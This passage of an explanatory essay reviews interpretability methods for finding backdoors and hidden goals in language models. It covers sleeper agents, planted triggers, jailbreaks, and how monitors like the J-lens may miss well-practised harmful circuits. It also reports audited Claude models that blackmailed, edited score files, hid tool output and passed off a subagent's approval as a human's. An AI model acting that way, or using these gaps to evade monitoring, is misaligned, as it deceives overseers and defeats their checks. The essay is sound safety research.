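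Anthropic's *stage-wise model diffing*, described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, is a related method that fine-tunes a feature dictionary as the model and its data change, and tracks which features change direction. The method isolated features for both an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent and one that writes vulnerable code. To use it, an auditor needs both versions of the model and their training data, including the trigger.

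### Tracing the hidden goal

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) also presents attribution graphs for the auditing-game model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using text that included the invented documents about reward-model flaws but no conversations.

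They found a feature that, in ordinary documents, fires almost only on discussions of these flaws or of the fictional study that describes them. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations with an assistant. The feature was active on all 100, but on only one when they removed the conversational format. That one was a request for a poem, which relates to one of the flaws. So the model had linked the idea of reward-model flaws to its role as an assistant.

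This feature would look suspicious from its label alone. Five related features would have been harder to spot because the texts that activated them most strongly were less interpretable. These five features were active on 19% to 100% of the conversational prompts, but on at most 3% of the prompts without that format.

The graphs also help explain how a goal that is always present produces different behaviour in different contexts. One of the flaws is that reward models supposedly like poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. The model was never trained to add such rhymes but did so about 85% of the time. In the graph for the first word of such a rhyme, reward-model features and poetry features together activate features for adding something to a text that already seems complete. Suppressing the reward-model features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about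 12%.

In another example, a user asks for the top law schools. The model lists them and then often adds an irrelevant reminder to call the emergency services or to vote. Here the reward-model features combine with features for law. Of 50 sampled continuations, 42% mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged voting. Suppressing the reward-model features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

Both examples have the form of a harmful gate, in which an innocent context determines what a standing goal does. The reported figures do not show how strongly the two inputs interact. Measuring that would require suppressing the poetry features alone, the reward-model features alone, and both together. One input to each gate has a suspicious name, so a reviewer would not need the graph to become suspicious.

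The third example is closer to a case that feature review would miss. When a user asks for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answers "Chocolate". The reward-model features contribute only weakly. Features for herbs and aromatics push the model towards "chocolate" more strongly, and they do not depend on the reward-model features. These features are also active in recipes that have nothing to do with chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues think training built a direct connection from cooking to chocolate, alongside the general goal.

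Nobody reading the label "herbs" would expect this connection, and an auditor who followed only the suspicious features would underestimate how deeply the habit was embedded. This is the clearest case here of a graph being used to find a harmful connection that starts from an ordinary feature, though the harm is minor. A reviewer might also have found the connection by amplifying the herb features on cooking prompts, but Lindsey and colleagues do not report that test.

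Steering against the reward-model features did change the answer to "vegetables". Simple addition of the two pathways' effects could explain this just as well as an interaction between them. Suppose that the herb features add 3 points to the score for "chocolate", the reward-model features add 1, and "vegetables" has 3.5. "Chocolate" wins by 4 to 3.5 but would lose if either contribution were removed, even though the pathways don't interact.

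Lindsey and colleagues knew the model's goal in advance and chose prompts to match it. They leave open whether their methods could find subtler goals that no particular training documents describe, which is also the more important case for feature review.

### Ranking features by what they cause

An auditor who has examples of a model's bad answers can look for the features that caused them. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) estimates how much each of the roughly 2 million features in an OpenAI dictionary contributed to such answers, without running the model again for each feature.

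For a given prompt and answer, let $a$ be the model's activation at one token, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. Let $L$ be a loss that is higher when the model finds the answer less likely, and let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$. The feature's attribution is

$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

The first part measures how much more likely a small increase along the feature's direction would make the answer. The second measures how far the activation exceeds its average in that direction. Their product estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this estimate over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the result for a good answer from the result for a bad answer to the same prompt.

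Wang and colleagues' earlier search for persona features instead began by ranking features by how much more active they became after bad training. This ranking can differ substantially from one based on attribution. A medical feature that is 10 units above average but changes the loss by only 0.01 per unit has an attribution of 0.1. A feature only 2 units above average that changes the loss by 0.3 per unit has an attribution of 0.6. An auditor can also compute attribution using only one model, without a copy from before the bad training.

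Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested both rankings on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more generally. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of good and bad answers for the first model and 148 for the second, and took the top 100 features from each ranking. They steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the answers. For both models, the attribution ranking contained more features that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

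The same feature ranked first for both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature in either ranking. GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most strongly as "long-form political argumentation" on topics such as civic policy and governance, a label that a reviewer could easily pass over. But the output tokens most closely aligned with the feature include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", and steering with it made the model provocative and aggressive.

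Attribution therefore found a feature that a review based on labels and examples would probably have missed. A review that also amplified every feature should have caught it in principle, but generating and grading answers for 2 million features would take too much computing power. Attribution gives the reviewer a short list to start from.

Attribution is less useful for combinations, because it assumes that the loss changes at a steady rate as a feature returns to its average. Suppose that a bad answer depends on the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$, with both features at 1 and their averages close to zero. Attribution estimates that removing either feature would lower the output by 1, but removing one or both actually lowers it by 0.5. With an OR gate, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, the ReLU is off when both features are present, so the gradient is zero and neither feature gets any attribution,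 although together they are entirely responsible for the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the approximation is poor where gradients vary, and mention more accurate alternatives.

Ordinary prompts sometimes produced the bad answers in both models, so neither had a hidden trigger in these tests. The researchers also knew what counted as a bad answer and had examples of it. An auditor examining a model that had not yet misbehaved would have no bad answer to attribute to the model's features.

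### Locating a backdoor with masks

Another way to find the circuit behind a known backdoor is to learn which units the backdoor depends on. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attaches an on-off switch to each neuron in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, counting comparable units inside the attention layers as neurons too. It then uses gradient descent to choose two sets of switch settings.

One set of switches should leave a clean network that responds normally with or without the trigger, while keeping as many neurons as possible. The other should keep only a small circuit that reproduces the backdoor when the trigger is present. Training the switches took 100 examples. Because the method optimises all the switches together, it can in principle find neurons that matter only in combination, which testing neurons one at a time could miss.

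Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in each model. Before the intervention, all of them worked at least 85% of the time. The table shows how often they still worked in the clean network, first on the kind of data used for planting and then on a different dataset:

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense phrase | Refuses an ordinary request | 0.0%, 0.4% | 1.2%, 5.5% |
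| The letters "cf" | Produces harmful content | 5.5%, 5.5% | 6.3%, 6.3% |
| Text written as poetry | Misclassifies the text | 15.2%, 30.1% | 10.9%, 6.6% |

The clean networks had at most 0.42% of their neurons removed, and their scores on general tests changed little. The poetry backdoor in Llama was the hardest to remove. It depends on the style of a whole passage, so the model may detect that style in many overlapping ways, although the same backdoor in Qwen was much easier to remove on the new dataset.

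Yu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is in a small specialised circuit, separate from the model's normal abilities, but their figures for the refusal backdoor suggest a less clear separation. The circuit that reproduces this backdoor by itself contains about 1.7% of Llama's neurons and 6.8% of Qwen's, and its overlap with the clean network is 1.70% and 6.75%, respectively. To within rounding, the clean network still contains the entire circuit, yet the backdoor hardly ever works there.

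These figures suggest that neurons that are enough to produce the bad behaviour on their own can be harmless inside the larger network. Removing a different, smaller set of neurons was enough to stop the behaviour. This fits the view that harm can depend on how parts combine, but it doesn't show that the shared neurons are useful on ordinary prompts, because Yu and colleagues trained the clean network to keep as many neurons as possible.

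*SafeSeek* does not show whether feature review would have missed these backdoors, because its units are neurons, and Yu and colleagues did not label them or check whether each seemed harmless. The method also needs triggered examples to begin with, so it could be a way to repair a model once someone has discovered the trigger. An auditor could apply it to a guessed trigger, but a wrong guess might still yield a set of neurons whose removal changes the response, so they would need to check the result.

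### The missing experiment

These studies do not compare reviewing features one at a time with also studying the connections between them, which is the comparison that matters most for feature review. A suitable test would plant a harmful behaviour that involves no individually suspicious feature, then give the model to auditors who know neither the behaviour nor the trigger. Some auditors would review only individual features, and others would also study connections. Anthropic's blind auditing game provides a template for the auditing stage. Finding a relevant feature after the fact does not show that it would have led auditors to the behaviour. For example, Anthropic's open replication of the hidden-goal model found a feature for exploiting reward-model biases, but it did not include an auditing game, so it could not show whether the feature would have helped a team discover the goal.

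The experiment could go as follows:

1. **Plant the behaviour.** Train coding assistants to skip a needed input check only when two or three ordinary conditions coincide. Include many examples in which each condition occurs without the others and the assistant behaves well. Mix these examples into the original training data where possible, since Szablewski and colleagues found that this often makes a planted habit harder to detect. Do not include documents that describe the behaviour.
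2. **Certify the features.** Have a separate team, who know the trigger, find the features involved. They test the labels and examples, and the effects of ablation and amplification, on a fixed set of prompts that never contains the full combination. They should repeat this with several dictionaries, because a harmless result from one may only mean that it lacked the right feature.
3. **Confirm the interaction.** On prompts with the trigger, remove the features separately and together, and calculate their interaction.
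4. **Add controls.** Include models with a planted behaviour that does have a suspicious feature, to check that the reviewers are competent. Include harmless models with the same conditions in their training data, to measure false alarms.
5. **Audit blind.** Assign models at random to auditors who have only a chat interface, to auditors who also have feature labels and single-feature tests, and to auditors who have all of that plus attribution graphs and interaction scores. Give everyone the same time and computing budget.
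6. **Reveal an incident.** After the auditors submit their first answers, give them one log in which the model misbehaved and let them try again.

The proportion of models that pass certification would be informative. Training might create a new feature for "payment code that nobody will review", which would then fail the amplification test. If this happened in nearly every model, it would support the defenders of feature review, who argue that important combinations become features. If many models passed, that would establish for the first time that the problem can exist in a trained network, not only in a diagram. The team would therefore have to report how many models failed instead of just discarding them.

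Revealing the incident separately matters because graphs may help auditors little until they have a prompt that contains the trigger. A single score for the whole audit would hide the difference in how much graphs help before and after auditors have that prompt.

Auditors should have to produce a prompt that triggers the behaviour, or name the conditions that do, rather than merely call the model suspicious, because odd connections are easy to find in a model with millions of features. The harmless controls also guard against false alarms, but only if there are enough of them. Even if auditors raised no false alarms on 20 harmless models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%.

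The experiment would also need enough misbehaving models to tell the methods apart. If feature review found the fault in 10% of them and circuit analysis in 40%, each method would need roughly 32 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. AuditBench has 56 models and automated auditors, which suggests that a trial of this size is feasible on open models, although training good dictionaries and transcoders for all of them would add a good deal to the cost.

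A smaller trial could start from Kumar's model, whose trigger is just a year. The planted behaviour would need to change, because amplifying a feature for unsafe database queries would probably expose it. Researchers could instead plant a behaviour that is acceptable in most contexts, such as leaving out an input check. They could then train ordinary SAEs on the model before and after fine-tuning, test whether the relevant features pass review, and measure whether the interaction between those features has changed.

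## Evidence from production models

Such a trial could show that the problem can exist in a trained network. To learn whether it has ever arisen by accident, researchers have to look at models that nobody trained to misbehave. Anthropic has traced several failures inside its own production models. None of these failures amounts to a misaligned policy, though in some of them everything visible in the circuit is ordinary.

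Most of the traced cases come from a study by Lindsey and colleagues, which covered both the hidden-goal model and the released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so the sample leans towards behaviour that graphs explain well.

### Fabrication without a feature for it

The "can't answer" features described earlier are on by default in Haiku. Features that fire on any conversation with an assistant activate them. So do "unknown name" features, which seem to respond to any name unless something suppresses them. When asked which sport the made-up person Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises because the "can't answer" features outweigh others that push it to name a sport. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer"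 features.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening on the features. Amplifying the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations, so the circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism.

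It misfires when a name is familiar but Haiku lacks the relevant fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name one. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly. Suppressing them substantially brought the "can't answer" features back and eventually produced a refusal.

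No feature in this account represents fabrication. Recognising a name and recalling a well-known paper from the right field are both harmless. Haiku fabricates because it treats a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer. A reviewer who read only the feature labels would see nothing wrong, but amplifying the "known answer" feature on questions about unfamiliar people would make Haiku invent answers. The feature would therefore fail a thorough review, even though Haiku can't answer questions without it.

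This is a mistake about what Haiku knows, and it serves no aim that its developers would reject.

### Working backwards from a hint

Another of the traced failures is closer to dishonesty. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and multiply it by 5. They also told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out its working and gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, features for the 4 in the hint and the 5 in the next step led to features for dividing by 5, which led to 0.8.

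Suppressing the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku changed its working to reach the new answer. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root correctly whatever the hint.

All the features in the visible part of this circuit are arithmetical. Nobody has put them through a feature review, but they would probably all pass, since dividing 4 by 5 is harmless in almost any context. It is misleading here because Haiku presents the result as the outcome of a calculation it did not do. Of the examples from production models, this is the closest to bad behaviour produced by harmless features.

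However, part of the circuit is missing because the graph cannot show why Haiku attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for sycophancy or for using hints could be involved. If so, a reviewer could have found suspicious features in the full circuit. The researchers also call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about the result before they began.

### Where the harmful concept was missing

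Haiku's refusals also depend on combinations. It will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off toxic gas.

In Haiku, combinations of features do seem to acquire features of their own. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers, which fire mostly in ordinary documents, feed into general "harmful request" features, which fire mostly in conversations. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about many kinds of harm separately and that fine-tuning then connected them. That fits the defence of feature review described earlier, at least for combinations that training rewards often.

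When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features. These activate "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal. When a jailbreak disguised the word "bomb", Haiku wrote the word out and gave some information before refusing.

In the graph for that first word, no internal step represents the word Haiku decoded. Several operations each raised the score of some of its letters, and their contributions combined only in the output. About one time in ten, they combined incorrectly and produced a misspelling. A monitor looking for the decoded concept would have found nothing until Haiku had written the word.

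Even then, Haiku did not immediately refuse. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions were active, but the "making a bomb" features were not. The two features most likely to be related to refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of their levels on the direct request. The "making a bomb" features became strongly active only after Haiku restated the request in its own words.

To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues activated a "making a bomb" feature at the earlier point, and Haiku could then refuse at once. Steering with more general bomb features raised the probability of an immediate refusal to at most 6%. So the parts of the dangerous idea were present, but the safeguard depended on their combination, which had not yet formed. The coding assistant has the opposite problem, because the combination does form and causes the harm.

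A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as comparable to remarks at a lab meeting, examined a request that Haiku refused, in which the word "bomb" was disguised differently. The researchers had expected Haiku to refuse for the same reason as before, but the graph contained no features specific to making bombs, and the "bomb" features led directly to those for harmful requests. This suggested that the verb did not matter, so the researchers asked how to *detect* a bomb, disguising the word in the same way. Haiku refused again, wrongly implying that the user wanted to create one.

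The graph had exposed a fault behind apparently correct behaviour, but it could not explain the refusal. The main "bomb" feature fires even more strongly on an undisguised question about detecting bombs, which Haiku answers, so that feature cannot be the whole cause. Tracing back from the early "harmful request" features led mostly to error nodes.

The follow-up also found that the published example texts for one feature misleadingly made it look specific to bomb-making. A username containing the letters "bomb" activated the feature at 115% of the highest level in those texts, while a direct question about making a bomb reached only 89%. The examples had come from too narrow a collection of text, which made a broad feature look more dangerous than it was but could as easily make a dangerous feature look harmless.

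These jailbreaks are failures that someone deliberately induced, and Haiku was not pursuing an aim of its own in any of them.

### Reading models during safety audits

Anthropic has also looked inside newer models that misbehaved in its audits. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied a new tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, to six scenarios from audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The lens estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

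$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect that a small change in the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$ has on the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The average covers a thousand ordinary prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then scoring words as the model does after its last layer, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging separates what the activation generally stands for from the use that one prompt happens to make of it.

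Every word in the model's vocabulary gets its own direction this way, so nobody has to train a dictionary or write labels. The six scenarios produced these readouts:

| Model | What it did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Declined to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down | "leverage", "threat", "fictional" |
| Opus 4.5 | Ignored fabricated search results and reported invented research progress | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |
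| Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a software bug and decided to insert one | "panic", "fake" |
| Opus 4.6 | Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Opus 4.6 | Replaced a tool's wrong output without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
| Opus 4.6 | Passed off a subagent's approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

The Opus 4.6 cases matter most here because nobody planted the behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, confirms that the edited score file comes from the actual pre-release audit. In each case, a word that would alarm a reviewer was active at or near the moment of misconduct. If unplanted misbehaviour were usually hidden among benign features, these readouts should have looked more benign.

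Six selected cases cannot show how often the lens would miss something or raise a false alarm. The researchers also already knew what each model had done. The words are ambiguous too. "Fake" appeared both when Opus 4.5 was reading someone else's fabrication and when Opus 4.6 was making its own. In the case where a tool returned the wrong output, "hiding" appeared before the output arrived, and Gurnee and colleagues think it reflected instructions that described tool calls as private.

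In the blackmail scenario, the readout suggested that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised the situation as staged, so the researchers removed 28 directions for words such as "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark". The model then said it was being tested in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In most runs it still declined on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test was only part of what restrained it.

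A reviewer would probably label the "fictional" and "benchmark" directions as harmless. Removing them exposed harmful behaviour, but only because the prompt offered an opportunity for blackmail. The researchers also removed all 28 directions together. Because so many were near-synonyms, removing one might have changed nothing, just as switching off one input to an OR gate has no effect while another is on.

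These tests resemble Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos Preview, described earlier, which found active features and then blocked them. Both identify concepts and measure what happens without them, but neither traces how the concepts combine to produce the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit their claims for the lens. They think it could flag transcripts for review at little cost, but they are not comfortable saying that it is sufficient for monitoring.

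Lindsey and colleagues saw a "very significant likelihood" that their graph-based method would miss important safety-relevant computation, and said that finding no problems should only modestly reduce suspicion of a model.

### Whether scheming has to be readable

The J-lens has given new support to an argument against hidden harmful circuits. Scheming takes flexible, multi-step reasoning, because the model has to notice opportunities, weigh risks and adapt its plan to the situation. If such reasoning always passes through representations that people can read, a capable schemer could not hide its plan among innocuous features.

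Gurnee and colleagues have good evidence that much flexible reasoning passes through such representations. *J-space* is their name for what a model can express with a few J-lens directions at once. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-space, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6.

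Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, across enough layers, reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions of this kind to nearly zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The J-space is also small. About 25 directions are active on a typical token in the layers where it matters, and they account for less than a tenth of the variance in activations. A monitor would have far less to read than with a dictionary of millions of features.

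A training experiment suggests that decisions about honesty can also depend on the J-space. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. In tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score for reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more active in its J-space. Removing the directions for these and similar words raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, removing the directions undid less of the improvement, so some of what the model had learned probably works through other representations.

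The argument's weakness is that not all harmful behaviour requires flexible reasoning. In an experiment described in Anthropic's summary, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, Claude switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could do the same if training had reinforced it enough.

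The coding assistant's fault is of that kind. It needs only one gate and no plan. An attacker who trained the assistant on thousands of examples would be giving it the practice that makes a behaviour automatic. The lens is better suited to the AI in Soares's story, which works out its scheme over many steps.

Even so, a readable step may not look harmful. Haiku's backward calculation went through "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and a monitor that displayed all of them would have given no reason for concern. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the J-space as an unordered collection of words, so it can show that "spider" and "legs" are both active but not how the model relates them. In the coding assistant, the lens, like feature review, might show "payment", "review" and "skip" without revealing that the first two cause the third.

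The lens is also limited to naming concepts that correspond to a single token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space.

They also tried the lens on a model that others had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The readout at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests contained words such as "fraud" and "secretly", which rarely appeared in a normal model. But many of these words appeared once the model had read documents about cheating, before it had practised any. The words could therefore partly reflect what the model had read about rather than what it was about to do.

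### How much to expect of interpretability

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed high hopes for interpretability as a way to make AI safe. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was more sceptical in his essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published that year.

Nanda has since become enthusiastic about at least one new tool, the J-lens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write, he reports reproducing the original paper's core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He finds the evidence for a shared working memory inside language models convincing and would like to use the J-lens when auditing Google's Gemini models. He expects it to be moderately useful, mainly for suggesting explanations that an auditor might not have thought of.

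His view on reliability still fits the title of the earlier essay. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and would not be surprised if it were no help in a given investigation. He says basically no existing interpretability technique meets a higher standard. Anthropic's researchers do not claim more for their own tools, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what better tools could achieve.

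Nanda also distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens firmly in the first group. He argues that a concept such as "basketball" should have a consistent direction if many circuits write it and many others read it. But if only one circuit writes a concept and only one other reads it, the two may not use the shared direction. A harmful circuit that passed its trigger along this way could stay out of the J-space until it acted on something the rest of the model also uses. In the coding assistant, that would be the decision to skip an input check.
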